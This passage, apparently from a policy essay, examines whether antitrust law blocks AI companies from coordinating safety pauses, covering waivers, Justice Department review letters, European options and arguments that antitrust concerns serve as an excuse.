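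*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November, collects answers from a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications." Another thought that even asking officials to weigh safety against competition might conflict with the engineers' case. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts or count their answers, so these are informed opinions rather than survey results.

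*The Prompt* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) explains that the agencies are replacing their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which gives them a chance to provide that guidance. The waiver debate tends to obscure a weakness of such guidance. A review letter states only what the Justice Department intends to do, so private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue. If the four companies had obtained a letter in August, their subscribers could still have sued in September.

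European companies have even fewer options. Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe has nobody to ask for a waiver. The European Commission can in fact declare an agreement legal on its own initiative, but it seems never to have done so. It can also send companies informal guidance letters, and it issued the first in 2025.

### Law, caution and convenience

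A company that signed a binding pause could face treble damages under antitrust law, so its lawyers would have good reason to advise against it. For most other forms of cooperation, the fear is much greater than the legal risk. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

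Caution explains part of the gap. Even a company that expects to win may not want to spend years in litigation, and its lawyers lose nothing by advising against a meeting with rivals. Nobody seems to have counted the safety projects that companies dropped for this reason, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The companies' actions suggest that the fear of antitrust lawsuits has a fairly small effect on ordinary cooperation. In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous abilities in their models. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. In 2026 three of the leading companies held talks for weeks without an antitrust waiver.

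Antitrust law can also be an excuse, because it does not stop a company from delaying its own model, letting in outside evaluators or publishing its test results. A company that says the law prevents these steps is really worried about losing customers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse." That is too harsh for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, but it is a fair warning about the broad exemption that companies have reportedly sought since.

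An antitrust waiver would not by itself produce a pause in AI development. The companies would still need a way to check that the others had stopped, and Chinese developers would have to stop too or the Americans would lose their lead. A company that wants to show that antitrust law is the obstacle could send the Justice Department a specific plan that names the test that would trigger a pause, the auditor and the conditions for resuming work. If the department refused to approve it, Congress would at least know what an exemption had to cover.
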